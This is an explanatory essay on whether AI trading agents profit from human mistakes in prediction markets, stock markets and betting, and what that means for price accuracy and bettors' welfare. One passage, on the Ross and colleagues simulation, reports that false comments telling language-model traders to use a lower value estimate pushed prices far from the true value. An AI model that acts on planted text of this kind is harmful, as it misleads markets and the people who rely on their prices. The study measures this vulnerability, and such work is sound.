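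The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. On Polymarket they could search for markets themselves instead of choosing from 29 fixed series. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models chose well or Polymarket's prices were more favourable. The models may also have lost less because they traded less. One placed no trades on Polymarket, and the others placed between 18 and 155.

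These results contrast with those of the founder in Alexander's article, whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. The founder built a system to make money, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same basic tools so they could compare them. People whose systems lost money are also less likely to appear in articles.

### Two fleets of agents and their owners

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems whose agents traded for thousands of users over about six months. The researchers work for the laboratory that built both, so they had little reason to exaggerate the losses.

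The first fleet used real money to trade 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes and online fads) for 21 days from late February 2026. It had 3,505 accounts, all run by a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and selling once cost 4.6%. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money. Owners as a group still withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, which is possible if the worst losses fell on small accounts or if a few accounts won a lot.

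From June to August 2026, the second fleet traded perpetual futures, which are derivatives that track an asset's price and never expire. Most of these accounts traded pretend money at live prices. Barton and colleagues compared them with individual traders on the same exchange over four days in August.

| | AI agents | Individual traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
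| Bets that the price would rise | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median time a position stayed open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The comparison covers only four days, and the individuals came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. But the simulation made the agents' results look better, because their orders never moved the price and they paid none of the funding charges on these contracts. Fees do not explain the result either, since the fleet lost $217,000 over the first seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 without them.

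The agents made basic mistakes in how they borrowed. They typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times their stake, whether markets were calm or volatile, so a 10% fall in price would cost half the stake. The median position lost 0.1% in the calmest sixth of cases and about 1% in the most volatile sixth. Forced closures, in which the exchange ends a position before its losses exceed the stake, affected 3% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses.

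The agents also missed chances to take profits. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, and almost half of these ended in a loss. A fixed rule for taking profits and cutting losses would have added 0.39 percentage points to the average position's return.

One of the agents' mistakes was to favor assets listed in their prompts, so an outsider who knew the prompt's layout could have predicted some of their orders. Each prompt listed nine assets: the three that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three that had traded most. Agents made 46.5% of their purchases and short sales in listed assets, when random choice would have given 8.9%. They chose the third-biggest gainer, which was listed, 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not, even though the two were otherwise alike.

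### Agents that nobody asked to look for mistakes

None of these tests directly examines whether AI traders will specialise in profiting from human error, because nobody told the agents to look for it. Wang's agents read public prices and headlines about some of the most closely watched companies, where trading firms compete hardest. Prediction Arena's agents accepted other people's offers, but on Kalshi the traders who made offers gained from the mistakes of those who accepted them.

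The models were also mostly mid-size or several months old, and none of the tests used the strongest models available by December 2026. Larger models might forecast better, but when Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from their second fleet to a group of leading models, they found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions over such short periods.

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In October 2026, 200 agents each traded $100,000 of pretend money for seven trading days. Together the accounts gained 0.62%, while the S&P 500 fund gained 1.86%, and 35 of the 200 agents beat the fund. Seven days is far too short to measure skill. Much of the shortfall came from semiconductor stocks that many of the agents held.

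A better test would have agents post offers on thousands of small prediction-market contracts, starting with a trading rule based on biases researchers have measured. An ordinary algorithm would follow the same rule alongside them. Any difference in profit would show what the AI added, for example by reading the news and withdrawing an offer before an insider accepted it.

### Language models that chase trends

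Laboratory markets make it easier to identify mistakes because the experimenter sets the asset's value. In one common design, cash earns 5% each round, and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. The experimenter buys back all shares for 14 at the end. A share is therefore worth 14 in every round, because 0.7 is 5% of 14. Someone who pays 20 earns only 3.5% a round on average and gets back 14. But people in these markets often bid the price far above 14 before it crashes.

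*Dissecting AI Trading* studied experimental markets filled with copies of 14 language models. An agent was more likely to sell when the price was above what it had paid, even after accounting for its price forecast. The agents also expected recent price changes to continue. A 10% rise in the latest round added about 6 percentage points to the return they forecast over the next ten rounds, even though the instructions gave them enough information to calculate that the share was worth 14. They acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do, so their wrong forecasts were more likely to lead to bad trades.

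Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used nearly the same design with six models, compared them with 19 markets of people, and reached a much more favourable conclusion. The table converts both experiments' results into the typical gap between the price and the true value of 14.

| Traders | Experiment | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | *Dissecting AI Trading* | 0.03 |
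| Llama 3.3 70B | *Dissecting AI Trading* | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | *Dissecting AI Trading* | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Dissecting AI Trading* | 10.7 |
| People (average price across markets) | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |

The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced large bubbles, while its successor of the same size priced the share almost perfectly. Another reason is that *Dissecting AI Trading* mainly examined individual habits, which appeared in models that kept prices near 14 as well as in those that did not. A tendency to follow trends does little harm in a market where the price hardly moves. Even the worst models kept prices closer to the true value than people did, although the human markets ran for 30 rounds and the markets in *Dissecting AI Trading*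 for 20.

Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee tested whether investors copy one another, and found that language models made more rational decisions than people and relied mostly on their own information. Garcia (2026) found that language models' demand for a stock was 45% lower when it had gone viral, whereas people tend to buy more. But when language models bargained as buyers and sellers in a simple market in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than they do among people.

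### One model profiting from another's mistakes

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, came closer to testing whether AI can exploit predictable errors. Six participants forecast the next price of an asset worth 60, and their forecasts determine the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The price is the average forecast plus the average dividend of 3, divided by 1.05 to reflect 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, it is about 98, so a mistaken forecast nearly comes true when everyone shares it. Participants earn up to 1,300 points a round for accurate forecasts, and nothing if they are off by more than 7.

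Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. Three of them forecast values at or very near 60, five produced bubbles much like those of human participants, and the other seven avoided bubbles but made biased forecasts. Models of moderate ability caused the most trouble, because they could extrapolate a trend but did not work out the asset's value. In a market of six different models, bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, though only two of the six produced bubbles on their own.

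They then placed one stronger model among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a small model that chases trends.

| Stronger model | Its points per round | Points per round for each Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 |

Both stronger models began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash went further by predicting the other agents' forecasts, and it earned more than they did. GPT-5 Mini mixed the trend with the asset's true value for too long and earned less than the agents whose mistakes it might have exploited. Recognising an error therefore did not guarantee a profit from it. Agents earned points for accuracy and did not take them from one another, so the experiment only partly tests trading profits.

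### People against programs

In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM ran the first laboratory market in which people and software agents traded with each other. Someone who values an item at $3 might buy from someone willing to sell for $2, and the price determines how they split the $1 gain. The programs consistently gained significantly more than the people did. Prices also stayed far from the level that matched supply with demand, although earlier markets of only people or only programs had reached it reliably.

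The programs were simple. One used a modified version of a method called ZIP, which *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* describes. Under ZIP, a seller who will accept no less than $2.00 might start with a 10% profit margin and ask for $2.20, then raise or lower the margin as it watches other trades. ZIP's designer did not intend it to beat people. De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, later ran similar contests with newer programs. The IBM result shows that software can earn more than people by bargaining well, without any model of human psychology.

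Later experiments have mixed people and programs for other purposes. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and trained bots traded contracts on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. There appears to be no published laboratory market in which people trade against language models, so nobody has directly measured how much these models could win from people.

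*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study, suggests that whether AI agents profit from human error depends on what each side knows. In its model, AI traders learn only from prices, while each person also has some private information about the asset. The least sophisticated people use their own information correctly but ignore what the price reveals about everyone else's.

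The AI traders out-earn even unsophisticated people only in a narrow range of conditions. If people's private information is very accurate, they do better by using it directly. If it is very poor, prices contain too little information for the AI to learn from. Heavy noise trading also makes prices hard to learn from. In the study's numerical example, unsophisticated people always earn more than the AI once the standard deviation of noise orders exceeds 0.3 times that of the asset's value. The most sophisticated people always earn more than the AI.

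Each AI trader's profit also falls towards zero as more of them use the strategy. Noise traders in this model trade at random, so the model does not cover an AI that forecasts biased orders. It fits Wang's results better, since Wang's agents had only public information.

### Handing the account to an agent

Brokers such as Robinhood and Public now offer AI agents to individual customers. An agent's discipline could help people who trade too often, but Barton and colleagues' data suggest that the results depend heavily on what the owner asks the agent to do.

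Users of both fleets set sliders for settings such as risk and how often to trade. In the second fleet, each step up in risk raised borrowing by about 0.4 times the stake. When users named a level of borrowing in their written instructions, the agents mostly followed it. Trend-following agents with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum accounted for about 62% of forced closures but held only about 11% of positions. Trend-following agents on lower settings held 411 positions and had no forced closures. Overconfident owners could therefore pass their mistakes on to agents that act on them at any hour.

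Warnings did not help. When agents calculated how far the price could move before a forced closure, they still took positions of the same size. Those that stated the figure had forced closures in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Barton and colleagues concluded that limits have to be built into the system that places the orders. In the first fleet, the 87 owners who used only the sliders and never chatted with their agents did best, with 41% making a profit. However, the group was small and may have differed from other owners in other ways.

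Delegating trades to AI agents can also replace scattered mistakes with shared ones. If 1,000 people each buy or sell one share at random, their orders mostly cancel, typically leaving an imbalance of about 32 shares. If 1,000 agents make the same one-share mistake, the imbalance is 1,000 shares. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in the first fleet bought the same memecoin within an hour.

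Agents can make the same trades without communicating. Fayaz and colleagues kept some of their agents isolated and let others read one another's posts or notes. All 50 agents based on Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten isolated ones. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second.

Communication increased the overlap in agents' holdings for two of the four model families. Excluding the S&P 500 fund, isolated DeepSeek agents had an average of 14% of their money in the same stocks as one another, compared with 30–40% for DeepSeek agents that could communicate. Reading a new post made agents more likely to repeat its wording but had no detectable effect on their trades that morning. Trading rules took one to four days to spread through a group. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there was only one group for each combination of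 model and way of communicating.

Shared mistakes of this kind are easier to forecast than most human ones, because a trading firm can often buy access to the model that makes them, give it the morning's news, and see what it buys. The forecast would be imperfect, since copies of one model do not always make the same choices. In Wang's tests, runs that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

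## Effects on the accuracy of prices

People who never trade also rely on prices. Newspapers print prediction-market odds as forecasts, and an article in a US Army intelligence journal proposed using them as early warnings of security threats. It therefore matters whether AI traders that profit from human error also bring prices closer to an asset's value, or to an event's true probability. Only some ways of profiting do this.

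Selling what people overpay for makes prices more accurate. When a contract worth 8 cents sells for 10, competition among sellers brings the price down to about 8.5 cents. This removes most of the error, so anyone who reads the price as a probability gets a better forecast.

Trading ahead of people's orders may not make prices more accurate. In the earlier example, the trader who bought a $50 stock ahead of small investors' orders brought forward part of the next morning's rise. This makes the price more accurate sooner if the company is worth $60, and less accurate sooner if it is worth $40. The trader makes 20 cents a share in both cases.

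A market maker with no competitors can profit without changing the price, by continuing to sell at 10 cents to customers willing to pay it. Programs that learn to limit their trading, like those studied by Dou and colleagues, also leave more of the error in the price than competing traders would.

### Why some error has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that competition cannot remove every error from prices as long as research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, traders who paid for research would do no better than those who looked up the price for free, so nobody would pay. But then prices would not reflect any research, and it would be worth paying for again. They concluded that a market settles where prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, which leaves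 those traders enough profit to cover their costs.

In their model, research can reveal one part of an asset's payoff, and nobody can know the rest in advance. Everyone else tries to infer the researchers' findings from the price, but random changes in the asset's supply, which play the role of noise trading, blur the message. People pay for research until those who pay are no better off than those who don't. At that point, the share of the researchable part that the price fails to reveal, measured by variance, is

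(e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here c is the cost of research, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the researchable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part.

Suppose the two parts are equally uncertain, so n = 1, and a is 0.001, meaning a trader would pay about $5 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $100. If research costs $50, the price fails to reveal 10.5% of the variance in the researchable part. If AI cuts the cost to $8, that share drops to 1.6%. When the researchable part has a standard deviation of $2, someone who sees only the price typically misestimates that part by 65 cents if research costs $50 and by 25 cents if it costs $8. Cheaper research makes prices more accurate, but they remain imperfect as long as research costs anything.

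### If mistaken traders leave

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula for how informative the price is. If half of the noise disappears, traders can infer more from the price, and the number paying for research falls until the price is as informative as before. This fails only when there is no noise at all, because the market then never reaches an equilibrium.

This result depends on each trader being too small to move the price. In Kyle's model, informed traders do move it, and each can cover the cost of research only if there is enough noise trading. The table extends the earlier calculation to markets with less noise trading, and shows how many informed traders can afford the research and how far they move the price towards the true value.

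| Standard deviation of noise orders | Research costs $50 | Research costs $8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 11 traders, 92% | 39 traders, 98% |
| 500 shares | 6 traders, 86% | 24 traders, 96% |
| 100 shares | 1 trader, 50% | 7 traders, 88% |
| 20 shares | none, 0% | 2 traders, 67% |

Prices become less accurate as mistaken traders leave, but cheaper research makes up for much of the loss. If AI cut the cost of research from $50 to $8 and also removed nine-tenths of the noise from mistaken trades, the price would move 88% of the way to the true value instead of 92%.

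Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets* applies similar reasoning to a proposal to let only skilled speculators trade. Most of the winners' profits come from less skilled speculators. If those speculators were excluded, the elite would compete for a much smaller pool of profits, which would probably make prices less accurate unless someone subsidised the market. On Kalshi, customers who overpay for "Yes" already provide something like that subsidy.

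### Correction in real markets

Mistaken traders also make prices less accurate while they are trading. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examined how prices on Intrade, a now-closed prediction market, responded to the release of US election polls. After each release, trading surged, much of it by inexperienced traders, and prices became less efficient. Efficiency recovered only when more experienced traders arrived over the following hours. Software that monitors the market continuously could shorten that delay.

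Skilled traders must also be able to bet enough to correct prices. On Kalshi in 2024, 86% of election traders were male and half were under 30, but Crane and Strumpf found that traders' political preferences did not bias prices. They attribute this to traders who cared about profit and ignored their own politics. On PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, traders' positions followed their registered party more closely. Crane and Strumpf's theory predicts this when profit-motivated traders cannot set the price.

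Sportsbooks, which often limit customers who win, seem to contribute less to price accuracy than exchanges, where customers bet against one another. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 presidential election to see where new information reached prices first. Two exchanges, Polymarket and Betfair, accounted for nearly 85% of this price discovery. None of the sportsbooks ranked among the leaders.

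Evidence from stock markets mostly suggests that algorithms make prices more accurate. Research that Aldridge reviews found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative, and that high-frequency firms tended to trade against temporary pricing errors. But more accurate prices do not always help small investors. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched in 2020 from matching orders in batches to continuous matching, prices of small and mid-sized companies became more efficient, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individuals who traded smaller stocks lost more.

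### A simulated market with more and more AI traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to prices when language models replace noise traders. The simulated market ran for 100 rounds and had one asset, whose true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through, and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Noise traders placed random orders, a market maker charged a fixed spread of 0.5%, and the price moved in proportion to net buying.

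The average gap between price and value fell steadily as the share of AI traders rose. When every trader was a copy of the same language model, the gap was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded more boldly on mispricings. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded the most cautiously.

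The simulation leaves out the problem that Grossman and Stiglitz raised, because the agents received a free estimate of the asset's value in every round and did not have to earn enough to stay in the market. The results show that language models can use good information when they have it, but the simulation did not test whether they can find it.

**Agents that act alike.** Ross and colleagues also worried that many AI traders would make the same mistakes. They split each agent's trades into a response to the gap between price and value and a remainder, which might reflect recent trends or a limit on cash. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out as more agents join. If they are correlated, some of the error stays however many agents there are:

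variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Ross and colleagues presented seven models with 64 trading situations and estimated the variance of one agent's remainder at 0.021. They estimated the permanent part, which is that variance multiplied by the average correlation between agents, at 0.010. Averaging over ten independent agents would cut the variance to about 0.002, but averaging over ten agents this similar would cut it only to about 0.011, and adding thousands more would hardly reduce it further.

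More capable models were more alike in this respect, even when they came from different companies, so using several providers might not help much. The evidence is thin because all 21 pairs come from the same seven models.

In another version of the market, all the agents read eight false comments each round that said the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower one. The more AI traders there were, the less accurate prices became, and with only AI traders the price error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time. When the comments were a mix of ordinary market chatter, all the models traded in the right direction every time.

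This was a harsh test, because nobody in the market both knew the true value and was free to ignore the comments. In a real market, other traders could profit from the agents' predictable error by betting against them, which would push the price toward the true value. Noise-trader risk would limit how much those traders were willing to stake.

### How accurate prediction-market prices are

A market is calibrated when events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time, and so on for other prices. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, Tabarrok (2026) reports on a study of about one million questions from Polymarket, Kalshi and two other forecasting platforms. The forecasts were highly calibrated overall but had consistent errors in some important subjects.

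A market can be well calibrated without being informative, as Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting winners. Decker prefers the Brier score, which also rewards forecasts for separating likely events from unlikely ones, and finds that prediction markets consistently beat other forecasts except sports betting odds, which are also market prices.

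*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to find where the errors are. The table gives results for Kalshi. The last two columns convert Le's estimates into the share of 70-cent contracts that would pay out, ignoring any general lean towards "Yes" or "No".

| Subject | Average gap between price and payout rate | 70-cent contract, 12–24 hours before closing | 70-cent contract, a week to a month before |
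|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 points | 78% | 83% |
| Entertainment | 2.2 points | 68% | 72% |
| Finance | 1.6 points | 70% | 77% |
| Weather | 1.6 points | 68% | 73% |
| Sports | 0.8 points | 71% | 74% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.7 points | 70% | 72% |

Political prices stand out for staying too close to 50%, and Le found the same pattern on Polymarket. This is consistent with Crane and Strumpf, since a price can be too close to 50% without favouring either party. Le's analysis also excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95, so it misses many of the long shots on which Bürgi and colleagues found the largest percentage losses.

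In Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts took place at prices further from the true probabilities than single-contract trades did, although one might expect large trades to come from better-informed people. Political favourites there were underpriced, which would have favoured a trader who bought them. It is less clear that buying favourites would keep working, because many political contracts depend on the same few elections. Once Le allowed for this, about half of the variation in the estimates was statistical noise.

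AI traders can also find errors to exploit in markets on small or specialised subjects. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that the markets did worse than simple statistical forecasts, perhaps because few of the people betting know much about epidemics. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and notes that a bias can survive when few informed traders oppose it. An AI trader could profit from errors like these and make prices more accurate, as long as the market is large enough to cover the cost of its research.

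### Who makes the prices accurate

A small minority of accounts may be responsible for most of Polymarket's accuracy, according to *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (Gomez-Cram et al., 2026). The study covers 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. It compared the direction of each account's trades with what random trading would have produced (LeCompte, *Wisdom of a Few?*). About 3.1% of accounts won more than luck could explain, and 44% of these still qualified as skilled when tested on new data.

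Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that skilled traders' trades predict later prices and final outcomes, and respond immediately to news. Most of the trading volume comes from everyone else, whose trades do not improve accuracy and whose losses fund the skilled traders. This is close to what one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz.

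Profit doesn't reliably show who belongs to that group. Skilled traders and market makers together earned a little over 30% of the profits, and most of the rest went to accounts that could have won by luck.

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, looked more closely at one kind of skill. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a contract that would pay if the US struck Iran by 28 February cost 20 cents, and one with a deadline of 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but gave it about a 27% chance (0.20 / 0.75) of coming by 28 February if it happened that year. The US struck Iran on 28 February.

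Comparing the two prices shows how much of a trader's profit came from knowing whether something would happen and how much came from knowing when. Someone who bought 100 of the 20-cent contracts made $80. By Fan and colleagues' formula, about $7 of this came from betting that there would be a strike and about $73 from betting on the date.

Only about one-eighth of the information in the prices of these geopolitical contracts concerned when events would happen, rather than whether they would. One day before the first news report, Polymarket prices implied at least a 50% chance for 56% of the 193 unscheduled geopolitical events that already had a contract trading, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison group.

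A few accounts nevertheless seemed to profit from skill at timing. Fan and colleagues estimated that 1.4–3.8% of the accounts that had made or lost money on timing in at least five sets of deadlines had real skill at it. Among accounts that profited from timing, the top 1% made 80% of the profit. To test whether these accounts' trades helped predict events, the researchers forecast whether an event would happen within three days, first from prices alone and then from prices plus each group's recent buying. Adding the skilled accounts' buying did not improve the forecasts.

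The skilled accounts may still have made prices more accurate. Their purchases may already have raised the price, in which case knowing who had bought would add no information beyond the price itself. Gomez-Cram and colleagues tested a different claim, on all kinds of markets, so both studies could be right. But Fan and colleagues' result means that a large profit from timing is not enough to show that the trader gave everyone else an earlier warning.

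Automated traders provide a clearer example of profit without better forecasts. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* presents a study by Joshua Della Vedova of 222 million trades. Individual traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and made $133 million because they got better prices. A program that pays 49 cents for $1 contracts that win half the time makes 1 cent on each on average, whereas a person who wins 51.3% of the time but pays 53 cents loses 1.7 cents. The program can still be useful, since its offers let other people trade.

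More money in a market does not automatically make its prices more accurate. Decker used a natural experiment on Polymarket, where people who win a bet tend to put much of the money into the kinds of market they already trade. Because winning is partly luck, some markets receive extra money more or less at random. This extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. Decker adds that the prospect of a larger market could still encourage people to build better forecasting systems, which would improve prices later.

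Traders make a wrong price more accurate by moving it towards the true value, but each trader earns more if the price moves less. In Kyle's model, a hundred competing traders bring the price almost all the way to the true value, but together earn only about a fifth of what a single trader would. If AI traders kept making large profits from mispriced assets, much of the human error would probably still be in the prices.

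## Effects on human welfare

More accurate prices help people who never trade, while people who trade badly bear most of the cost. Their losses are transfers to other people. When a program sells someone an overpriced long-shot bet, for example, the buyer's money goes to the program's owner. Whether the transfer reduces total welfare depends on what it costs to move the money and on how losing it affects people.

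### Transfers, fees and the cost of competing

A transfer does more harm when it goes from poorer people to richer ones, because losing $100 hurts most in a small budget. In India, transfers often go in that direction. Patankar and Rath had income figures for only 55% of the individual derivatives traders in their sample. About three-quarters of those traders declared less than ₹500,000 a year, or about $5,600. In the year to March 2026, this lower-income group accounted for 43% of individuals' trading and 53% of their losses.

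Fees are also partly a transfer. Brokerage made up 44% of Indian individuals' trading costs, and the government's transaction tax, which funds public spending, made up 27%. Some of the brokerage is profit. The rest pays for staff, computers and advertising that could have been used elsewhere, and only this part is a loss to society as a whole.

Traders also spend money on beating one another. In the version of Kyle's model where research costs $8, 39 informed traders spend $312 finding out the same fact, which one of them could have found for $8. The other $304 moves the price 98% of the way to the true value instead of 50%, which may be worth the money if people outside the market use the price. Trading firms' spending on winning races by a few millionths of a second is harder to defend, since nobody outside the race needs the price that soon.

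### Two economists and a pillow

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about the filling of a pillow. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that it was natural. Bob put the chance at 10% and thought polyester more likely. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the question only by cutting the pillow open, so the winner would also pay $50 to replace it. Each of them expected to gain

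0.9 × ($100 − $50) − 0.1 × $100 = $35.

Economists usually count a deal as an improvement if everyone involved wants it, and both men wanted this one because each expected to end up $35 richer. But whatever was in the pillow, the $100 would only pass from one man to the other, and losing the $50 would leave them poorer overall.

An outsider can see this without knowing what is in the pillow. Under Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion, the outsider picks a probability between Joe's and Bob's, applies it to both people, and compares their combined position with and without the bet. The bet is inefficient if it worsens their combined position at every such probability.

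Some people would object to adding one person's dollars to another's, but another version avoids this. On Joe's odds, the bet earns Joe $35 on average and costs Bob $85, so both would do better if Bob handed Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. On Bob's odds, both would do better if Joe handed Bob $80 instead.

Suppose an AI trader in a prediction market sells a contract for 10 cents to someone who thinks it is worth 12. Whatever the true chance of the event, the trade leaves the two of them together poorer by the real resources used to run the exchange and make the forecast.

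A bet can leave people worse off overall even if it costs nothing to run. Suppose two people have $10,000 each and bet $2,000 against each other at even odds on an inflation figure, because each is sure of being right. One ends up with $12,000 and the other with $8,000. If an extra dollar matters less the more money someone has, the loser gives up more well-being than the winner gains. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as is commonly assumed, the total harm is the same as if each had thrown away $202, whichever of them understood inflation better.

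### Where the criterion gives no answer

The transfer itself does not violate the criterion. If an AI trader could take a careless bettor's money at no cost, and neither cared about risk, their combined wealth would be unchanged and the trade would pass. Someone who thinks the trade unfair needs a separate argument.

Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion also gives no answer when the two sides' beliefs imply different ones. Suppose Bob had thought there was a 90% chance that the pillow contained poison, and that discovering poison would be worth $100 to the public and leave no need to replace the pillow. The bet would then lose an average of $35 in total by Joe's odds and gain $85 by Bob's, so Brunnermeier and colleagues would leave the market alone. The same problem applies to prices, because the value of a bet that reveals information depends on what there was to find out.

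It also cannot judge a person acting alone, such as someone who puts all their savings into one company, or a mistake that everyone shares. The outsider must also have good evidence that somebody's beliefs are mistaken. Trading records sometimes provide this evidence. For example, people tend to lose money on shares in their own line of work, and these purchases cannot be insurance, because the shares are likely to fall just when the buyers' jobs are at risk.

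Brunnermeier and colleagues also examined the defence that mistaken traders pay for useful research. In their example, two people may or may not face opposite risks, and one of them can pay to find out. If they do, they can insure each other. When their beliefs agree, the research is therefore worth twice as much to the pair as to the person who pays, and too little gets done. If they disagree about the odds, the payer also expects to win money from the other and so spends more on research. But disagreement makes the research less valuable to the pair, because knowing more lets them gamble more. A little error can therefore lead to worthwhile research, but a lot can lead the payer to spend more on research than it is worth.

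### Paying for entertainment

Joe and Bob may have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the loss of a pillow. Enjoyment is the best defence of betting in general. Adults buy cinema tickets without expecting a financial return, and someone who loses $7.50 on an afternoon's football bets may have had a better time than a filmgoer. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the other side of the bet is a program. If AI traders compete and bring prices closer to fair, the entertainment gets cheaper, and bettors' losses still help fund the trading that produces prices other people use.

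The defence works well for lotteries. Research cited in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) finds that lottery players do not, on average, overestimate their returns. The defence works less well for sports betting. Brown and colleagues surveyed frequent sports bettors (444 of them, according to Stanford's IFDM, 2026) three times over two months and linked the answers to their betting accounts. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar bet. At that rate, someone who bets $200 a week and expects to break even would lose $780 a year.

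About 9% of participants were too pessimistic about their returns, and 10% overestimated them by more than 20 cents on the dollar. Those who bet on parlays, which pay only if every one of several outcomes happens, were much more overoptimistic than the rest. Participants were better educated and gave less biased survey answers than typical weekly bettors, so the average bettor's error is probably larger.

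Still, Brown and colleagues' results support part of the entertainment argument. They estimated that the best single tax on sports bets to correct for both overoptimism and weak self-control would be 4.97 cents per dollar, and that it would cut betting by 31%. Most betting would therefore continue even under a tax designed to offset the average mistake.

*Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets*, by Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, found that Brazilian bettors expected to get back about R$1.75 for each R$1 they bet, compared with a regulatory benchmark of R$0.85. The bettors gave both money and entertainment as reasons for betting. A sizable share of American bettors call betting an investment strategy, according to Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* (2026).

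Evidence on what people know about their opponents is much scarcer. Kalshi tells customers that they bet against one another, though professional firms post many of the offers. A person who enjoys testing an opinion against other fans might not pay the same price to test it against software, just as few people would join a friendly poker game if they knew that one player played for a living.

### Debt, savings and food

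The harm is easiest to see outside the market. More than thirty US states have legalised sports betting by phone since 2018, at different times, so economists can compare states that had legalised it with states that had not.

*Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), from the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, uses a national sample of credit records. After states legalised sports betting, the share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by about 0.3 percentage points on average, from 10.7%. Only about 3% of the population took up betting, so if they accounted for all the extra missed payments, their own rate rose by about 10 points, or nearly doubled. That figure is an inference, since the credit records do not show who bets, and it would be too high if some of the debt trouble fell on relatives or on people who already bet. Missed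 payments also rose, but by less, in counties just across the border from a state that had legalised, as one would expect if betting were the cause.

*Gambling Away Stability*, by Scott Baker and colleagues, tracks the bank transactions of more than 180,000 households. Households paid for legal bets out of savings, not by cutting other gambling or spending. Those already short of money also ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. Fortune reports that in states that legalised betting, household bets rose by $1,100 a year and net investment fell by nearly 14%. Bettors with little saved and a lot of debt spend twice the share of their income on sports betting that better-off bettors do, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026).

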